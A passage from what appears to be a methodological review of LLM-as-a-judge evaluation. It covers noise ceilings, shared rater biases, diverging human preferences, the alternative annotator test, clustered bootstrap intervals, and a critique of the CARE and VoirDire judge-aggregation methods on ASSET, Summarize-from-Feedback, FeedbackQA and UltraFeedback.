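The judge chose the majority label on 82% of items, while the average person did so on 88%. People have a small advantage in this comparison because their own votes count towards the majority. Over all items, the judge appears to agree with people slightly better than people agree with each other. When all five people agreed, the judge chose a different label 11% of the time. Five independent people are very unlikely to make the same mistake, so most of these disagreements are probably the judge's errors.

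The human figures for the separate groups are less informative because the researchers sorted the items by agreement, so alpha has to be 1.00 where everyone agrees and low where people disagree. In a simulation, Elangovan and colleagues showed that even random labels can seem to beat human agreement on disputed items. If two people have chosen different labels, a third label can't agree with them any less than they agree with each other.

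The term "upper bound" can also mislead. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets and reported an "upper bound" for some of the datasets. This bound is the average agreement between one rater and the combined ratings, so it describes a typical rater, and a good judge can exceed it. On recipe ratings, GPT-4o's rank correlation was 0.78, above the bound of 0.65. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports separate figures for a typical rater and an ideal model, the second of which is higher. A model can exceed even the higher figure by chance, because both its score and that figure come from a limited sample.

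When the target is a single person's choice, beating human agreement is better evidence. If a judge matched Summarize-from-Feedback's labelers 75% of the time, the model above would imply that the judge picks the better summary 87% of the time, compared with 84% for a labeler. But this assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the labelers'.

### When raters share a bias

The ceiling formulas treat everything raters have in common as true quality. Suppose half of the variation in each rating comes from quality, a fifth from a shared preference for long answers, and the rest from independent error. Two raters then correlate at 0.70, and the formula gives a ceiling of $\sqrt{0.70} \approx 0.84$ against one rater. A judge that measured quality perfectly would reach only $\sqrt{0.50} \approx 0.71$. One that also shared the raters' preference for length would reach 0.84, and no one could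 tell from the ratings that the extra agreement came from bias.

This is a practical problem for Summarize-from-Feedback, whose labelers tended to choose longer summaries. Bavaresco and colleagues likewise warn that people and LLM judges may agree because they have similar biases.

Narayanan's results show that the ceiling is little guide to what raters measure. In SummEval, both groups of raters are consistent enough for a high ceiling, from 0.84 to 0.98 for the experts' mean ratings and about 0.91 for the crowd workers'. Yet the largest judge, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers.

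A weak judge can't explain the gap, because the experts' own averages predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than the judge did. Narayanan also tested six sizes of Qwen2.5. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowd workers never exceeded 0.06. The crowd workers weren't rating at random, since each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Their ratings depended partly on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system wrote it. Narayanan ruled out summary length but didn't find the cause.

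The ceiling estimated from the experts' ratings is probably too high as well. The experts revised their ratings after seeing each other's scores, so their remaining errors aren't independent. The correlation of 0.90 between two experts on consistency partly reflects those revisions.

### When some items are harder than others

The simple formulas also assume that raters make equally large errors on every item. For preferences, the ceiling is lower if some pairs are harder than others. In the most extreme case, everyone would agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. Two people would still agree 73% of the time, but a perfect judge would also match a person only 73% of the time, because no judge can predict a random choice. The true ceiling for Summarize-from-Feedback therefore lies between 73% and 84%. Taking the majority of three labelers helps, which suggests that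 the ceiling is nearer 84%, because a majority would gain nothing in the extreme case.

For numerical ratings, Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, replaces the single error variance with a separate estimate for each item. If item $i$ has $m_i$ ratings with variance $s_i^2$, the error variance of its average is about $s_i^2/m_i$. With $n$ items, and $V$ for the variance of their average ratings, the ceiling is

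$$\sqrt{\frac{V-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s_i^2/m_i}{V}}$$

Items can have different numbers of ratings, but Cumlin recommends at least 50 items and three ratings for each. FeedbackQA's public ratings seem to fall short of that. Most pairs in Summarize-from-Feedback have only one choice, so its ceiling has to be estimated from the smaller sets that several people labelled.

Cumlin tested the method on four datasets of speech, films and music by splitting the ratings in each into halves. The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between the halves' averages. On one speech dataset, the prediction was 0.798 and the actual correlation was 0.801. The worst prediction was 0.258, where the actual correlation was 0.297.

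A ceiling for a whole dataset can be badly wrong for part of it. Cumlin studied a program that predicts how people rate the quality of speech recordings. Its correlation with their ratings was 0.87 overall, with a ceiling of 0.95. On undistorted recordings, the correlation fell to 0.62 and the ceiling to 0.82. These recordings differed less in quality, which made it harder for raters to agree, so part of the drop in the program's correlation came from the ratings. For the same reason, ASSET's overall ceiling is probably too high for its fluent sentences.

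### When disagreement isn't error

So far, we have assumed that each item has one true quality that raters report imperfectly. This assumption is reasonable if raters disagree because one of them overlooked a mistake, but poor if they read the same answers carefully and want different things.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement between raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair of answers as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better, unless every rater had at most a slight preference. 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who considered it significantly better.

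The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded likely causes, often more than one for a pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

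For example, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other 53. A rater could reasonably prefer either, and asking more people would show only how many like each kind of answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than noise. They agreed only moderately with each other on what caused the disagreements, with a kappa of about 0.59, so the percentages are rough.

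Some disagreement is still inconsistency. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had people compare answers in both orders. On difficult comparisons, people contradicted themselves about 33% of the time, counting a switch between a preference and a tie as a contradiction. The best LLM judges did so nearly a quarter of the time. Collecting repeat ratings is a good way to separate the two kinds of disagreement, because a person who gives the same answer twice but disagrees with a colleague probably has a different view.

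Judges' scores still have a ceiling when people have different views. The best possible judge then predicts the more popular preference rather than the true answer. In Summarize-from-Feedback, four labelers preferred one summary of the wedding-planning post and three preferred the other. If people in general split the same way, a judge that picks the first summary will match a random person 57% of the time, and no other choice would do better.

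A judge's score also doesn't show whether it recognises that people are divided. Zhang and colleagues found that LLM judges consistently named a winner on pairs of answers where raters diverged. This can unfairly penalise a chatbot that asks what the user meant or declines a risky request, when people disagree about whether it should. They also trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings. Its scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 where they diverged, so it was almost as decisive about the divided cases.

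One remedy is to compare the judge's grades with the whole spread of human ratings. Elangovan and colleagues group items by their median human rating, then measure how far the distributions of the judge's grades and people's ratings differ in each group. A similar comparison on SummEval's coherence ratings showed that Mistral Large never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of summaries. The method can miss errors on single items, so the researchers also recommend reporting the judge's agreement with people separately for items with high and low agreement among raters.

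#### When one person would accept two answers

A single rater may also find more than one label reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They are concerned that in most datasets raters have to choose one label, which hides the others they would have accepted.

Suppose that 60% of raters label a FeedbackQA passage "acceptable" and 40% label it "could be improved". Each person may consider only one label correct. Alternatively, 30% may accept only the first label, 10% only the second, and 60% may accept both but split evenly when forced to choose. Both cases would produce the same recorded labels. But a judge that answers "could be improved" would contradict 60% of people in the first case, while 70% would accept its answer in the second.

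Guerdan and colleagues tested commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They asked each model for a single label and, separately, for every label that could reasonably apply. The judges differed widely in how they chose when several labels fitted, so selecting a judge by its agreement with people's single labels could lead to a poor choice. In the final version of the study, which covers nine models, a judge selected this way performed up to 31% worse than one selected with multiple labels.

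That figure depends on an assumption about which other labels human raters would have accepted. The existing datasets don't record this, so the researchers tried a range of possible values. Their results show that the problem could be serious, but not how serious it is in practice. Their remedy needs only about 100 items for which raters gave both a single label and all the labels they found acceptable. With these, the researchers could correct the remaining single labels and select judges almost as well as with complete information.

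### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues propose a test of whether an LLM judge could replace one person in a group of raters. It needs at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, measure how closely that person's rating matches the others', and how closely the judge's does. For labels, closeness is the share of the others who chose the same one. For numerical ratings, it depends on the root mean squared distance from theirs.
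2. Count the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the lower cost of a judge, and Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
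4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The test compares the judge and a person against the same remaining raters, which avoids comparing a judge's agreement with a group to the agreement between two individuals. The test is also harder to pass when people disagree a lot, because it is harder to tell who is closer to the group. In a simple comparison of agreement figures, by contrast, heavy disagreement tends to make a judge look good.

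Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. GPT-4o passed on six of them with a plain prompt. No model passed on SummEval or MT-Bench, although GPT-4o-mini usually passed on SummEval samples when its prompt included four worked examples.

A judge can pass without being better than people. With a margin of 0.2 and enough items, a judge could pass if it were at least as close as a person on 70% of items and the person were at least as close as the judge on 80%. The test also rewards agreement with the group, so a judge that shares the raters' biases has an advantage. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test gives the majority label or the mean rating, whether or not the group is right.

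The average share from step 2, which the researchers recommend for comparing judges, can mislead when most ratings are similar. On SummEval, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had the highest average share, 0.62, but its correlation with the experts was 0.12. GPT-4o had a lower share, 0.48, but a higher correlation, 0.54. The researchers attribute this mismatch partly to the uneven spread of scores, which lets a judge raise its share by usually giving the most common score.

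Of the four datasets, only ASSET clearly has enough human ratings per text for the test. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which different people rated different items. It repeatedly draws several human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks that agreement among the ratings doesn't fall by more than an allowed amount. About 100 items are often enough. LLM judges passed in about half of the real cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

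### 4,500 rows but only 100 sentences

Random error in the ratings limits a judge's score, and the choice of items makes that score uncertain. ASSET's 4,500 rows cover only 100 simplifications, each with fifteen rows per aspect. If the judge misrates a simplification on one aspect, it will probably be wrong on all fifteen rows, so a confidence interval that treats the rows as independent will be too narrow.

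For an average such as MAE, a standard formula shows by how much. With $m$ rows per sentence, and errors that correlate at $c$ between rows from the same sentence, $N$ rows are worth only

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)c}$$

independent ones. Each aspect has 1,500 rows, fifteen per sentence. If $c$ were 0.3 (an invented value), they would be worth about 288 independent rows, and the correct interval would be about 2.3 times as wide as the naive one. More raters would hardly help. Even with thousands of workers per sentence, 100 sentences could never be worth more than 100/0.3, or about 333, independent rows.

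The same mistake affects correlations. If a judge's correlation with the mean ratings of 100 simplifications is 0.65, the usual 95% interval is 0.52 to 0.75. Using 1,500 instead of 100 as the number of items would narrow the interval to 0.62 to 0.68, which could make a small difference between two judges look well established.

A clustered bootstrap gives a better interval for either measure. The researcher draws 100 sentences at random, with replacement, from the original 100, including all of a sentence's rows each time it is drawn. The researcher recalculates the judge's score on this sample, repeats the process a few thousand times, and uses the range of the middle 95% of scores as the interval. To compare two judges, the researcher should score both on the same samples and calculate the interval for the difference between their scores.

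Narayanan did this for SummEval, whose 1,600 summaries come from only 100 news articles. Each of the 2,000 samples drew whole articles with all their summaries. For relevance, the judge's correlation with the experts was 0.52 higher than its correlation with the crowd workers (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58), a clear difference even with the wider interval.

A researcher should likewise resample whole questions in FeedbackQA, whole instructions in UltraFeedback and whole posts in Summarize-from-Feedback, each with all of its ratings or comparisons.

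## What have judge methods scored on these datasets?

CARE has a mean absolute error (MAE) of 27.6 points on ASSET, 1.33 on Summarize-from-Feedback, 0.73 on FeedbackQA and 0.62 on UltraFeedback. VoirDire, a newer method, has an MAE of 26.9 on ASSET and 1.35 on Summarize-from-Feedback. Both methods combine the grades of many small language models and do better than majority voting or averaging on these datasets. Whether the errors are small is hard to tell, because the scales differ and the main results don't include a constant predictor for comparison.

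### How CARE and VoirDire combine judges

Averaging reduces independent errors, but if ten judges all favour long answers, their average favours them too. CARE tries to separate such shared preferences from quality by looking only at the grades. It starts from the covariance matrix, which records how the judges' grades rise and fall together, and inverts it. The inverse, $\Theta$, shows how closely two judges' grades are related when the other judges' grades stay fixed. Zhao and colleagues split it into two parts:

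$$\Theta = S - L$$

$S$ is mostly zeros and holds the direct links between particular judges. $L$ has the simple structure that a few hidden factors would produce. CARE assumes that the strongest factor in $L$ is quality and that the weaker ones are biases. It then weights each judge by how strongly its grades depend on the quality factor. If the strongest factor were length instead, CARE would treat it as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify the quality factor when this is a risk.

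A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles preferences and yes-or-no labels. It assumes that the true answer has two possible values and that one hidden bias is either present or absent, which gives four combinations. It sorts the judges into three groups with no direct links between them, and uses how the groups' grades vary together to estimate how each judge grades under each combination. It then calculates the probability of each answer from these estimates.

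*VoirDire*, named after the questioning of prospective jurors, starts from an objection to this approach. Suppose quality and one bias vary independently and by the same amount. If the two swapped roles, the judges' grades would have exactly the same distribution, so no analysis of the grades alone could tell which was which. VoirDire therefore changes the texts. It shortens them, for example, or puts them in a block quote, and has the same judges grade both versions. If the quality hasn't changed, any change in the grades is bias or noise. VoirDire summarises these changes in a matrix $\bar{G}$ and reduces the part of the judges' grades $x$ that lies in the directions most sensitive to rewriting:

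$$\tilde{x} = x - \alpha\,\frac{\bar{G}x}{\lambda_{\max}(\bar{G})}$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\bar{G}$, and $\alpha$, from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the correction. VoirDire then weights the judges so that their combined scores keep items far apart but change little when an item is rewritten. The method depends on the rewrites leaving quality unchanged. Automatic checks reject a language model's rewrite if it drops a number or changes the count of negations, but they can't catch every change in meaning.

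### The errors on each dataset

The judges in both studies are open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. CARE uses 11 to 20 of them, and VoirDire uses 11 for numerical ratings and 20 for preferences. The table gives each method's MAE.

| Dataset | Study | Majority vote | Average | CARE | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | CARE | 31.15 | 33.66 | 27.63 | – |
| ASSET | VoirDire | 31.24 | 33.70 | 27.63 | 26.93 |
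| Summarize-from-Feedback | CARE | 1.417 | 1.394 | 1.325 | – |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | VoirDire | 1.434 | 1.453 | 1.392 | 1.346 |
| FeedbackQA | CARE | 0.822 | 0.830 | 0.730 | – |
| UltraFeedback | CARE | 0.851 | 0.686 | 0.623 | – |

On Summarize-from-Feedback, VoirDire's study reported an error of 1.346 for VoirDire and 1.392 for CARE. CARE's own study reported 1.325, but it used a different sample of summaries and different prompts, so that figure is not directly comparable. VoirDire did best on this dataset with $\alpha = 0$, which turns off the correction of the grades, so its advantage comes entirely from the choice of weights.

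The comparison on ASSET has a different problem. According to *VoirDire*, all the methods used the same judges and items. But its figures for CARE on ASSET, Yelp and Review-5K match those in CARE's own paper to three decimal places, including the standard deviations, while the figures for majority voting and averaging differ. On Yelp, for example, the error of majority voting is 0.923 in CARE's paper and 1.016 in *VoirDire*. The most likely explanation is that the researchers, two of whom also worked on CARE, copied CARE's results from the earlier paper. If so, the 0.7-point difference between CARE and VoirDire on ASSET may partly reflect different judges or different splits of the data.

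On FeedbackQA, Zhao and colleagues also tried adding inexpensive programs to the panel. GPT-4o wrote 30 of them, each scoring answers by simple rules for qualities such as structure, readability or relevance. They added one program at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the error on a validation set. With eight programs added, CARE's error was 15.2% lower than majority voting's.

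As with VoirDire on ASSET, the reported standard deviations understate the uncertainty. CARE's 0.730 on FeedbackQA has a standard deviation of 0.002, which measures only the variation between runs on the same few hundred answers. If the absolute errors had a standard deviation of 0.6 points (an invented but plausible figure), the 95% interval with 400 answers would be about ±0.06 points. The difference between two methods can be estimated more precisely, because both grade the same answers.

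### Why is the error lowest on UltraFeedback?

Dividing each error by the length of its scale makes the datasets easier to compare. Zhao and colleagues describe three of the scales in ways that don't match the public data, so for each of those the table also shows the result for another plausible scale.

| Dataset | Source of the target | Scale in CARE's paper | CARE's error as a share of it | Share on another plausible scale |
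|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | People | 0–100 | 28% | – |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | People | 0–7 | 19% | 22% (1–7) |
| FeedbackQA | People | 1–5 | 18% | 24% (1–4) |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0–10 | 6% | 16% (1–5) |

VoirDire's errors are 27% of the scale on ASSET and 22% on Summarize-from-Feedback. UltraFeedback, the only dataset scored by an AI, has the lowest error as a share of the scale, whether its scale is taken as 0–10 or 1–5. With a 0–10 scale, CARE's error on UltraFeedback is about a third of its next lowest, but with a 1–5 scale the two are nearly equal.

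LLM judges may match another language model's ratings more closely than they match people's. VoirDire's results on HelpSteer2's human ratings fit this idea. The average of the judges' grades was off by 0.981 points, or 25% of the 0–4 scale. On UltraFeedback, which also consists of chatbot answers, the average was off by 7% of a 0–10 scale or 17% of a 1–5 scale. However, the prompts were different, and UltraFeedback's target may be an average of four ratings, which would make it less noisy.

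UltraFeedback's scores may also lie close together, which would favour any method that grades near the middle. A constant predictor would test this directly. If the scores followed a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, always guessing the middle would give an MAE of about $0.80s$. These are the results for three possible values of $s$:

| Standard deviation of the scores | MAE of the constant | Share of that error CARE removes |
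|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 2% |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 22% |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 35% |

CARE's 0.623 could therefore be a respectable result or hardly better than guessing. The published results tables don't give the spread of the scores, but anyone with the 5,000 sampled items could easily calculate it.

The same question matters even more for ASSET. If workers' marks were spread evenly over the scale, always answering 50 would beat both methods. If a quarter of the marks were 100 and the rest were spread evenly, the best constant would be about 67, with an MAE of about 29, slightly higher than either method's. The true distribution probably differs from both, but these examples show that the panel could have an error of 27 points even if its scores reflected little about the sentences.

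### Where the two 26.8% gains come from

Both papers report an error reduction of up to 26.8%, but the figures come from different datasets and comparisons. CARE's figure comes from UltraFeedback, where its error is 0.623 and majority voting's is 0.851. Averaging does much better than majority voting on this dataset, and CARE's error is only about 9% lower than averaging's.

Zhao and colleagues also tested two weak supervision methods, designed to combine labels from unreliable sources. These methods estimate how reliable each judge is but don't model shared biases, so comparing CARE with the better of the two is the best guide to what modelling those biases adds.

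| Dataset | CARE's reduction against majority vote | Against averaging | Against the better weak supervision method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 11% | 18% | 5% |
| FeedbackQA | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | 6% | 5% | 3% |
| UltraFeedback | 27% | 9% | 8% |

VoirDire's 26.8% error reduction is on Yelp's star ratings, where its error is 0.508 and CARE's is 0.694. The CARE figure is one of those that seem to come from the earlier paper. VoirDire's error is 2.5% lower than that of the strongest competing method on ASSET, and 3.3% lower on Summarize-from-Feedback. The average reduction over all six scored datasets is 7.4%, or 3.5% without Yelp.

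Some of VoirDire's improvement may come from changing the overall level of the grades. Suppose two judges always react identically to rewriting, and both give one text 80 and another 60. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula turns these grades into 40 and 30. This keeps their order but makes them lower and closer together, which would reduce the MAE if the judges had been too generous. Real panels are less uniform, so the effect would be weaker. Still, the researchers chose $\alpha$ because it gave a low error, and the correction helped most on datasets such as Yelp, where $\alpha$ was 1, and ASSET, where it was 0.5.

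Even so, the tests are useful for ranking methods on the same target. Noise in the human ratings raises every method's error, so it is more likely to hide a real difference between methods than to create a consistent false one. In its paper, CARE has the lowest error of the five methods on all six scored datasets, which cover several quite different tasks. This is decent evidence that modelling shared biases helps a panel of small models match the target scores more closely. On UltraFeedback, the ranking shows only which method comes closest to GPT-4's scores.

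### Both methods used rated items to choose settings

Zhao and colleagues present CARE as a method that needs no labelled data, and its main calculation uses none. But they set aside 15% of each dataset, which would be 750 items in a sample of 5,000, and used the ratings of those items to choose among 11 settings. With so few options, there is little risk of picking one that did well by luck.

The comparison with averaging is less fair because averaging didn't use the rated items. A researcher with 750 of them could also use them to calibrate the average. Quantile matching cut the median error by 31% in Subasic and colleagues' tests, though it might help less here because those tests used other judges and mostly other datasets. CARE's advantage over averaging is at most 18% on these four datasets, so a calibrated average might well do better than CARE.

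VoirDire's search was much larger. The researchers used AI assistants to propose types of rewrite, and refined the list after seeing results, including validation results. For ASSET, 53 types passed their checks. They added one type at a time, keeping whichever reduced validation error most, and tried 30 combinations of two numerical settings for every candidate. They stopped at five types, by which point the search would have covered about 9,000 configurations.

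A search that large can find settings that suit the validation items by chance. Normally the test items would reveal this, but here the validation and test items overlap across splits. The researchers made five random splits, each with 10% of the rows for validation, and chose the configuration with the lowest average validation error over all five. The chance that a given row falls into at least one validation set is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. Those rows helped choose the configuration and also served as test items in the other splits. The effect is probably modest, but VoirDire's advantage over CARE on ASSET is only 2.5%. A fresh set of rated simplifications, used only for the final comparison, would test whether that advantage holds.

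The search also requires more grading. With 11 judges, five types of rewrite and 32 rewritten texts per type, the final configuration for ASSET needs 1,760 extra grades. Grading 32 rewrites for each of the 53 candidates would take about 18,700. Fewer rewrites might be enough, since eight per type gave most of the improvement on the scored datasets.

### Is 81.4% on summary preferences plausible?

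Zhao and colleagues also tested CARE on 5,000 pairs of summaries from Summarize-from-Feedback. CARE-Tensor chose the summary the labeler preferred in 81.4% of pairs. They compared it with the other version of CARE and with older methods, including GLAD, which estimates each judge's skill and each item's difficulty.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60.0% |
| Average | 68.3% |
| CARE-SVD, the version used for ratings | 69.5% |
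| GLAD, the strongest older method | 71.8% |
| CARE-Tensor | 81.4% |

The lead is too large to be sampling error, since the 95% interval for 5,000 pairs is only about one point either side. But the result is surprisingly high, well above the 72% agreement between two labelers and above the 77.1% that Huang and colleagues' largest reward model reached in its best batch.

The estimates of labeler error cast doubt on CARE's accuracy of 81.4%. If each labeler picks the truly better summary 84% of the time, and CARE's mistakes are unrelated to the labelers', CARE would have to pick the better summary about 96% of the time to reach that score. It is hard to believe that a panel of small models is so much more accurate than trained labelers.

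One possible reason is that the sampled pairs were easier than average. The sample comes from a repackaged collection of preference tests, and accuracy in this dataset varies a good deal between batches. CARE may also share some of the labelers' mistakes, for instance if both favour longer summaries. An explanation for part of the lead that reflects better on CARE is that many judges strongly prefer whichever summary comes first. CARE-Tensor could correct for that bias, while majority voting would suffer from it. Separate results for each batch, and for pairs in which the labeler chose the shorter summary, would help show which explanation is right.

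A user would need some labelled pairs to know which version of CARE to choose, because neither was better on every dataset. CARE-Tensor beat CARE-SVD by 12 points on Summarize-from-Feedback but did worse on Chatbot Arena, a dataset of votes on chatbot answers. On SHP, which contains votes on Reddit answers, CARE-Tensor's accuracy was 69.5%, majority voting's was 62.6% and CARE-SVD's was 54.3%.

### Results for larger models

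CARE and VoirDire use only small models as judges. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) tests ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest available in the first half of 2025. Its Reddit data come from Summarize-from-Feedback and include 1,680 coverage ratings and 1,597 accuracy ratings.

The paper's own method, Jury-on-Demand, trains a separate program for each judge to predict, from features such as a text's length, readability and topic, whether that judge will agree with people on it. For each text, the method selects the judges with the highest predicted agreement and averages their grades, giving more weight to those with higher predictions. It needs many human ratings, since 60% of the data go into training and another 20% into tuning.

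The table gives Kendall's tau between each judge's grades and the labelers' ratings, averaged over ten random splits.

| Judge or panel | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
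| Average of all ten models | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Average of the best models on validation data | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.38 | 0.43 |

A tau of 0.43 means the judge and the labelers ordered roughly seven in ten pairs of summaries the same way, ignoring ties. Most of these pairs contain summaries of different posts, so this figure isn't comparable with the 72% agreement between labelers.

Simple averages beat Jury-on-Demand on both aspects, although the paper describes its method as better than every alternative on every task. That description fits its tests on answers based on retrieved documents much better than those on summaries. The differences in the table are small compared with the standard deviations over the ten splits, mostly 0.04 to 0.08. Each test set also has only about 300 Reddit summaries, so the safest conclusion is that the more elaborate method had no advantage here.

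Gemma 3 27B graded accuracy as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro but graded coverage far worse, so a model's result on one aspect is a poor guide to its result on another. DeepSeek-R1's results look too low for such a capable model. Both it and Phi-4-reasoning, which had a tau of 0.01 for coverage, write out their reasoning before they answer. The prompt requires the score on its own line before the explanation, so the researchers' software may have misread some of these models' answers.

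These results can't be compared with those of CARE and VoirDire, because tau measures how well two rankings agree and MAE measures how far scores are from the reference scores on average. It is therefore unclear whether a panel of small models grades these summaries as well as one large model does. None of these studies tests a leading model from 2026.

The abstract of *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, by Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), mentions experiments on Summarize-from-Feedback, but all the paper's experiments use HelpSteer2. A judge often gives the same text different grades when asked again, so their method asks more often about texts whose grades vary a lot and less often about the others. In their tests, it needed about half as many queries as asking equally often about every text to reach a similar worst-case error. But that error is the distance from the judge's own average over 30 grades,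 so a judge could have an error of zero and still disagree with every human rating. The paper also compares the grades with human ratings, again on HelpSteer2.

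## Do results on these datasets carry over to current models?

Results on the four datasets only partly carry over to current models. Judges agree with people more often when texts differ a lot in quality, and all four datasets contain some plainly bad texts. Current models rarely write such texts, so a judge of their work mostly chooses between texts of similar quality. Judges may also have seen the ratings in training, since the ratings have been public for years and Google has trained judges on two of the datasets.

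### Close pairs are harder, even for a perfect judge

OpenAI's reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, under which a person picks the stronger of two texts about 95% of the time when their scores differ by 3 and about 62% of the time when they differ by 0.5. A judge that always picked the stronger text would agree with a person at the same rates, so the noise ceiling falls as texts get closer in quality.

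A real judge, GPT-5, showed the same pattern in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026). GPT-5 compared answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena and picked the one with the higher reference score in 66.3% of pairs when the scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. Landesberg used the reference scores supplied with the data and did not recompute them from people's votes, so they may differ from people's judgments.

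At these two rates, a judge's overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of pairs. If 80% of the pairs have a large gap and 20% a small one, the judge scores 88.5%. With the shares reversed, the same judge scores 71.9%.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) suggests that mistakes on close pairs may matter less than they seem to. Brocai and Becker had six small models compare pairs of texts in both orders and counted how often each model kept its choice. One of their two collections has 200 school texts that teachers had compared for how easy they are to understand. The table gives results for the quarter of pairs whose teacher scores were closest and the quarter whose scores were furthest apart.

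| Judge | Same choice, closest pairs | Same choice, furthest pairs | Rank correlation with the teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma-3-4B gave inconsistent verdicts on nearly all the closest pairs, yet its ranking was about as good as GPT-5.4-nano's. Across the six judges and both collections, ranking quality had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the furthest pairs, but only 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs. This is a good reason not to reject a judge for inconsistency on close pairs if it will be ranking school essays, which vary widely. It offers little reassurance for comparing two leading chatbots, where most pairs are close. Brocai and Becker acknowledge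 that close pairs will matter more as the systems being compared become more alike.

A judge's own confidence doesn't help identify the hard pairs. In tests on search results, *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that judges were about 85% to 93% accurate on pairs where they made a clear choice. On other pairs, judges contradicted themselves when the order changed, and in about 75% of those cases they were more than 95% confident both times.

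#### Choosing the best answer to one prompt

Correlations can hide the same weakness. Some prompts get good answers from every model, and others get poor ones. A judge that detects only this difference will have a decent correlation over the whole dataset, even if it can't identify the best answer to a given prompt.

Landesberg measured both abilities on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5's grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 within prompts. The practical effect is easier to see from the recovery rate, which compares the average quality of the answers that the judge picks with random choice and with perfect choice:

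$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}}-Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}}-Q_{\text{random}}}$$

GPT-5's recovery rate was 21%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ties were a large part of the problem, because GPT-5 gave both answers the same grade in about two thirds of comparisons. When it compared two answers directly instead of grading each alone, recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raised the second figure, but both methods were tested on the same pairs.

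UltraFeedback has four answers to each instruction, so a researcher can easily calculate correlations within instructions. This isn't possible with ASSET's ratings, because they cover only one simplification of each sentence.

### Does agreement fall on newer systems?

The clearest drop comes from machine translation. Bavaresco and colleagues tested the same models on ratings from the 2020 and 2023 rounds of WMT, an annual translation competition. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.63 to 0.22 for English to German and from 0.54 to 0.17 for Chinese to English. Correlations for the other five models in their main table also fell on both language pairs.

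Better translation systems probably explain some of this, but the raters and the scale changed too. In 2020, professional translators used a scale from 0 to 6, and the data include three ratings per translation. In 2023, some raters were semi-professional, the scale ran from 0 to 100, and the data include one score per translation, which probably lowered the noise ceiling.

Summaries show a similar difference. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) tested LLM judges on SummEval, which has summaries by older systems, and on InstruSum, in which language models summarised news articles according to specific instructions. With a full description of the scale in the prompt, the judges' average correlation with human ratings was 0.38 on SummEval and 0.15 on InstruSum.

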